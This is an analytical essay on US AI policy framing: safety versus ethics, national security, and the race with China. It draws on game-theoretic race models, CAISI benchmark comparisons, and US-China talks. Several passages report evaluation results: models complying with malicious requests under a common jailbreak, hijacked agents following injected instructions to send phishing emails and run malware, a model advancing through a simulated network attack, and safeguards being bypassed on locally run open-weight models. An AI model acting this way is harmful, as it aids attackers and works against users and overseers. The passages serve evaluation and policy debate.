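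The counts exaggerate the gap a little. The yearly ethics figures add up to 16, which is also the number of articles containing the word, although it appears more than once in five of them. The ethics row may therefore count articles, while the safety row must count uses, because one of its figures, 687, exceeds the total number of articles on the site. By the researchers' description, the word appears at most 26 times in the 16 articles. The safety words appear 1,688 times, so the gap is still very large.

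The figures do not show safety pushing ethics out. Wilfley and colleagues write that OpenAI "increasingly omits" the vocabulary of ethics, but the word "ethics" was absent from its site until 2019 and most frequent in 2024. They also give totals without adjusting for how much OpenAI published each year, so part of the growth in "safety" may come from OpenAI publishing more. And a company can discuss bias or privacy without using the word "ethics".

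OpenAI used the language of ethics in 17 per cent of its publications and 4 per cent of its web articles. Two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors, and Wilfley and colleagues think such partners encourage a company to discuss ethics explicitly. If so, policymakers who consult mainly AI companies are likely to hear about testing and risk, and less likely to hear from people who have been treated unfairly because of a model.

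### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

In her London speech during the Bletchley summit, Vice President Harris tried to join the two frames by broadening "safety" to include present harms. This suited an administration that had just covered both testing AI for weapons risks and protecting civil rights in one executive order. But a term that covers everything from a faulty benefits decision to human extinction is little help in deciding what to do first. The broader definition may also have made the whole programme easier to attack, since opponents of the fairness work could object to "AI safety" in general.

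Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a different approach that lets each side keep its own definition. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who disagree about principles, and are unlikely to resolve that soon, can still agree on an urgent practical step. Their best-known example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries accepted without sharing a theory of where rights come from.

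Stix and Maas wanted researchers on near-term and long-term AI problems to support the same policies even when their reasons differed. Both groups might support restricting the publication of dangerous research, for example, one because criminals could exploit it now and the other because it could make future systems harder to control. They could also work together on military AI, disinformation and technology that manipulates people.

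Stix and Maas support the proposal with historical examples. They think nanotechnology researchers lost political influence by quarrelling in public in the early 2000s. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences, by contrast, kept to agreed policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Three or four chosen cases can't establish a general rule, and the treaty had many other causes. Still, legislators can more easily excuse doing nothing when experts seem to be fighting each other.

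Stix and Maas acknowledge weaknesses in the approach. An agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It may also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on something like "responsible AI", which commits them to nothing.

Recent bills suggest that lasting agreement is possible on incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits, which are specific enough to enforce and can serve either safety or ethics if legislators define the harms broadly. The two sides' interests could diverge over preemption, because a safety advocate might accept weaker state laws on privacy or discrimination in return for strong federal rules on catastrophic risks. But at least one safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, objected to such a deal in the Great American AI Act.

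### What security leaves out

The narrower security frame conflicts more directly with the ethics frame than the broad idea of safety did. An office looking for cyber dangers has no instruction to look for discrimination. Trump's June 2026 order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the tests, and none of them has civil rights as its main job. The Brennan Center asked who in the government would be responsible for the testing process and called on Congress to set standards and establish clear accountability. Its question matters for civil rights too, because people harmed by a model need to know which agency should have protected them.

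Security agencies may also be a source of the harm. Just Security, which publishes analysis of national-security law, argues that language models increase the danger to privacy when the government collects Americans' data in bulk, because they make it easier to search records on whole populations and infer people's beliefs, associations and behaviour. An agency that wants to find foreign spies could see the same capability as a success. Trump has asked the NSA to decide which models need review and told intelligence agencies to make advanced models widely available to their staff, so the NSA is both an examiner and a customer of AI.

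The White House's proposals to Congress do address some harms outside national security, including child sexual exploitation and the unauthorised copying of people's voices and likenesses. Tech Policy Press agrees that these harms are serious but describes them as "visible, discrete, and politically legible". Discrimination by software is often none of those things. A rejected applicant sees one refusal, and only someone with records of thousands of decisions can tell whether there is a pattern.

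The best reply is that one law doesn't have to cover both safety and ethics. A Fox News opinion article proposes that the federal government set a single standard for the most powerful systems, where national security is at stake, while states handle consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools and workplaces. This division is sensible because intelligence agencies know more about weapons than state legislatures do, and state regulators are better placed to investigate a local landlord.

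The reply depends on states being free to do their part. The Great American AI Act would have preserved their general laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. Trump's December 2025 order, by contrast, cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as a reason to challenge state rules. If those challenges succeeded, an applicant whom a program had unfairly rejected for a job could still use the older civil-rights laws, but might never learn that a program had made the decision.

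## Does the safety frame conflict with the competition frame?

In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reports in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The safety and competition frames conflict when testing delays a model's release, but a government that wants to win may also want tests to learn what its own models and its rival's can do.

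The two frames conflict if testing slows developers down and a rival pulls ahead in the meantime. Safety helps careful developers compete if buyers prefer tested systems. Officials can also make safety work part of the competition frame by keeping the tests but justifying them as national security. American policy offers examples of all three relationships, though there is little evidence that safety wins customers.

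### The race argument

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the argument for conflict into mathematical form. Their model of a race to build the first very powerful AI works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
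3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk, ε, of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

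(s × e) ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for other cases, keeping µ at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
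| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. As one might expect, disaster becomes likelier with more teams and more enmity. It also becomes likelier when teams know more about capabilities. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. A team that knows it is only slightly ahead therefore takes fewer precautions.

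Both sides of the American debate can use this result. Someone worried about China can argue that the United States should widen its lead so that it can be careful without falling behind. A safety advocate can reply that reducing enmity also makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

The model can't show that safety and speed conflict, because its score, c − s, already assumes that they do. It also has a single finish line, whereas companies release new AI systems every few months and the loser of one round can win the next.

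### A game for two countries

A simpler game shows where the two frames differ. Two countries each decide whether to test their models before release. The invented numbers show what each outcome is worth, first to the United States and then to its rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| United States tests | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| United States skips | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival tests, the United States gets 7 by skipping and 5 by testing. If the rival skips, it gets 3 by skipping and 1 by testing. Skipping is better for the United States in either case, and the same is true for the rival. Both countries therefore skip and get 3 each, although each would get 5 if both tested.

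Now suppose that a race without tests ends in a serious accident, so each country gets −1 if both skip. Testing becomes the best reply to a rival that skips, because it yields 1 instead of −1. Skipping is still the best reply to a rival that tests, so each country would prefer that the other be the one to test.

The two frames thus differ partly in one payoff. If an accident would cost each country 20 and has probability p when both skip, that payoff is 3 − 20p, which falls below 1 once p is greater than 10 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent will want to keep racing, while someone who puts it at 30 per cent will want to test even if the rival doesn't, although the two could agree completely about China's intentions.

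They may also disagree about the 7, the reward for skipping the test when the rival doesn't. That reward would be smaller if skipping could cause an accident at home. If it fell below 5, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A quicker test would also help, because it would narrow the gap between 5 and 7.

### Testing the rival's models

CAISI's work on Chinese models is the clearest case of absorption. The AI Action Plan directed the office to evaluate them, and in September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some of them private.

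Several findings would interest safety advocates in any country. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

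Other findings concerned competition between the United States and China. CAISI compared prices, counted downloads and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) estimated the size of the American lead. It treated AI models like students sitting an exam, with a method called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

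p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(δ − θ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve more than nine in ten of the tasks on which DeepSeek's model had an even chance. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, because its new model performed much like GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

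DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of only two months. The results below help to explain the difference.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Cyber challenges chosen by CAISI | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Unpublished software tasks (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
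| Abstract reasoning, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek came close to the American models on the science and mathematics tests but fell well behind on the other three. Training on published questions could produce that pattern, though the tests also measure different skills. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which made it harder to pick ones that favoured American companies.

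In July, CAISI and the British institute assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code. The best American models did so about 20 times.

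### Measurement or trade policy?

A sceptic could object that these comparisons served trade policy. The Department of Commerce exists partly to promote American industry, and its head used the DeepSeek results to advertise American products. Publication may also have been selective. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, yet the Kimi K3 report appeared on 23 July. If officials made an exception for Chinese models, the public would learn about their weaknesses but not those of American models.

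Trade policy probably explains why CAISI tested Chinese models, but there is little sign that it determined the results. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 per cent less, on average, than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI thought GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, might resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than its Chinese competitors.

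Absorption can still change how officials interpret a score. An eight-month lead is good news in the competition frame, but in the safety frame it is also an estimate of how soon a dangerous ability may become available to anyone, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. But GLM-5.2's evaluators noted that people who run an open model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however strong they are.

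### Do tested systems win customers?

Officials in both administrations have said that safety encourages adoption, but download figures give only weak support for this. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, even though their safeguards were poor. But most of those downloads came before CAISI published its findings, and people who download a free model may care more about price than a hospital or bank would.

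OpenAI's gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, had more than 20 times as many first-month downloads as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The gap might reflect trust, but OpenAI is also far better known than Moonshot. Surveying large buyers on whether government test results had changed a purchase would be more useful than either download count.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri argues more broadly that safety and success go together. He says that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies find good governance speeds up their work, and that investment often flows towards regulated markets. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But car buyers could see some of the benefits of that regulation, while AI customers can't easily see that a model is less likely to help a terrorist. A company may therefore earn little from making its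 model safer in that respect.

### The case for speed

People who think AI could be harmful can still accept the best argument for speed. If China built the most powerful systems first, the United States would depend on Chinese precautions and might face a stronger Chinese military. The Action Plan added that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, the former diplomat Stephan Lang argues that exporting American AI can also spread American ideas about privacy and limited government, whereas China uses data and networks to monitor citizens and suppress dissent.

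How much testing slows developers depends on the rule. A 30-day review, the longest that Executive Order 14409 invites, would use up about an eighth of an eight-month lead. The 90 days in an earlier draft would use up three-eighths, and the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023 would use up three-quarters. For a review before release, these fractions may overstate the lost time, because a developer can work on its next model while officials examine the current one. A pause in training would slow the developer more, because it would stop that work too.

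Supporters of preemption also use the race argument. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. According to Abiri, its proponents warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The argument would have some force against fifty different licensing systems, but much less against California's SB 53, which doesn't make developers wait for permission to release a model.

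Roll Call found politicians using the race to justify very different policies. Representative Andy Barr, a Republican, wanted more coal power for data centres, while Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, wanted tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, agreed that the competition was real but said the race story was "used to unlock" policies, including preemption, that should be judged on their own merits.

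Meeks's proposal shows that a country can try to protect its lead without testing less. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions. But chip controls could also increase enmity, which makes the race more dangerous, so their overall effect on safety is uncertain.

### Two criticisms of race talk

Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to win a race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", makes sense only if the lead will last, the rules seriously slow developers down, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

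CAISI's later measurements complicate that point because they show the American frontier staying about eight months ahead. The two sets of figures come from different tests, and models that score similarly on an easy benchmark can differ widely on a hard one. But Abiri's conclusion doesn't require the lead to vanish. If a rival acquires each new ability eight months later, a country that has abandoned its safeguards gets a temporary advantage, then faces the same danger from abroad with fewer defences at home.

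In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) draw on safety engineering to argue that competition with China should not excuse AI from limits on risk like those proposed for nuclear power. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target far below that.

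They also blame AI safety organisations, arguing that they and the AI companies have used fears about both China and extinction to take decisions about acceptable risk away from elected bodies. They call the result "safety revisionism", in which terms such as "red-teaming" lose their strict engineering meaning but still reassure people. They warn that an army which adopts unreliable AI to keep ahead of China may make itself easier to defeat.

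Starr's limit was for power stations, not for the weapons that the superpowers were racing to build. The failure rate of a reactor part is also easier to estimate than the chance that a future model will escape control. But Khlaaf and West are right that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Trump's order calls for assessing how capable a model is, and the FRONTIER Act would have verifiers weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but neither sets a limit like Starr's.

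### Talking to the rival

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed at the White House in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said AI should always remain under human control.

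Bessent described a more practical agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to discuss testing methods and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

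The incident channel could keep China from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, for example if an American company's runaway AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. Congress had not passed such a requirement by December, so American officials might have nothing to share until a company chose to tell them about an incident.

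The rivalry continued alongside the talks. Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Shenzhen, Trump acknowledged that AI had some dangers but said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation of it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. The two governments could compete and still cooperate on safety because warning each other about accidents and comparing test methods would not oblige either to delay a model.

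Amodei's call for AI companies to pace development, which Altman and Musk supported, is a harder test of whether the two frames conflict. American companies that slowed down together would lose little ground to one another, but they could still lose ground to China. A joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newcomers.

Amodei's November outline includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model could help build its successor. This wait could delay research as well as sales. If Chinese developers didn't wait and nothing else changed, an eight-month US lead would be gone after three or four generations of models. An agreement with China could prevent that loss, but each country would need a way to check that the other's laboratories were waiting.
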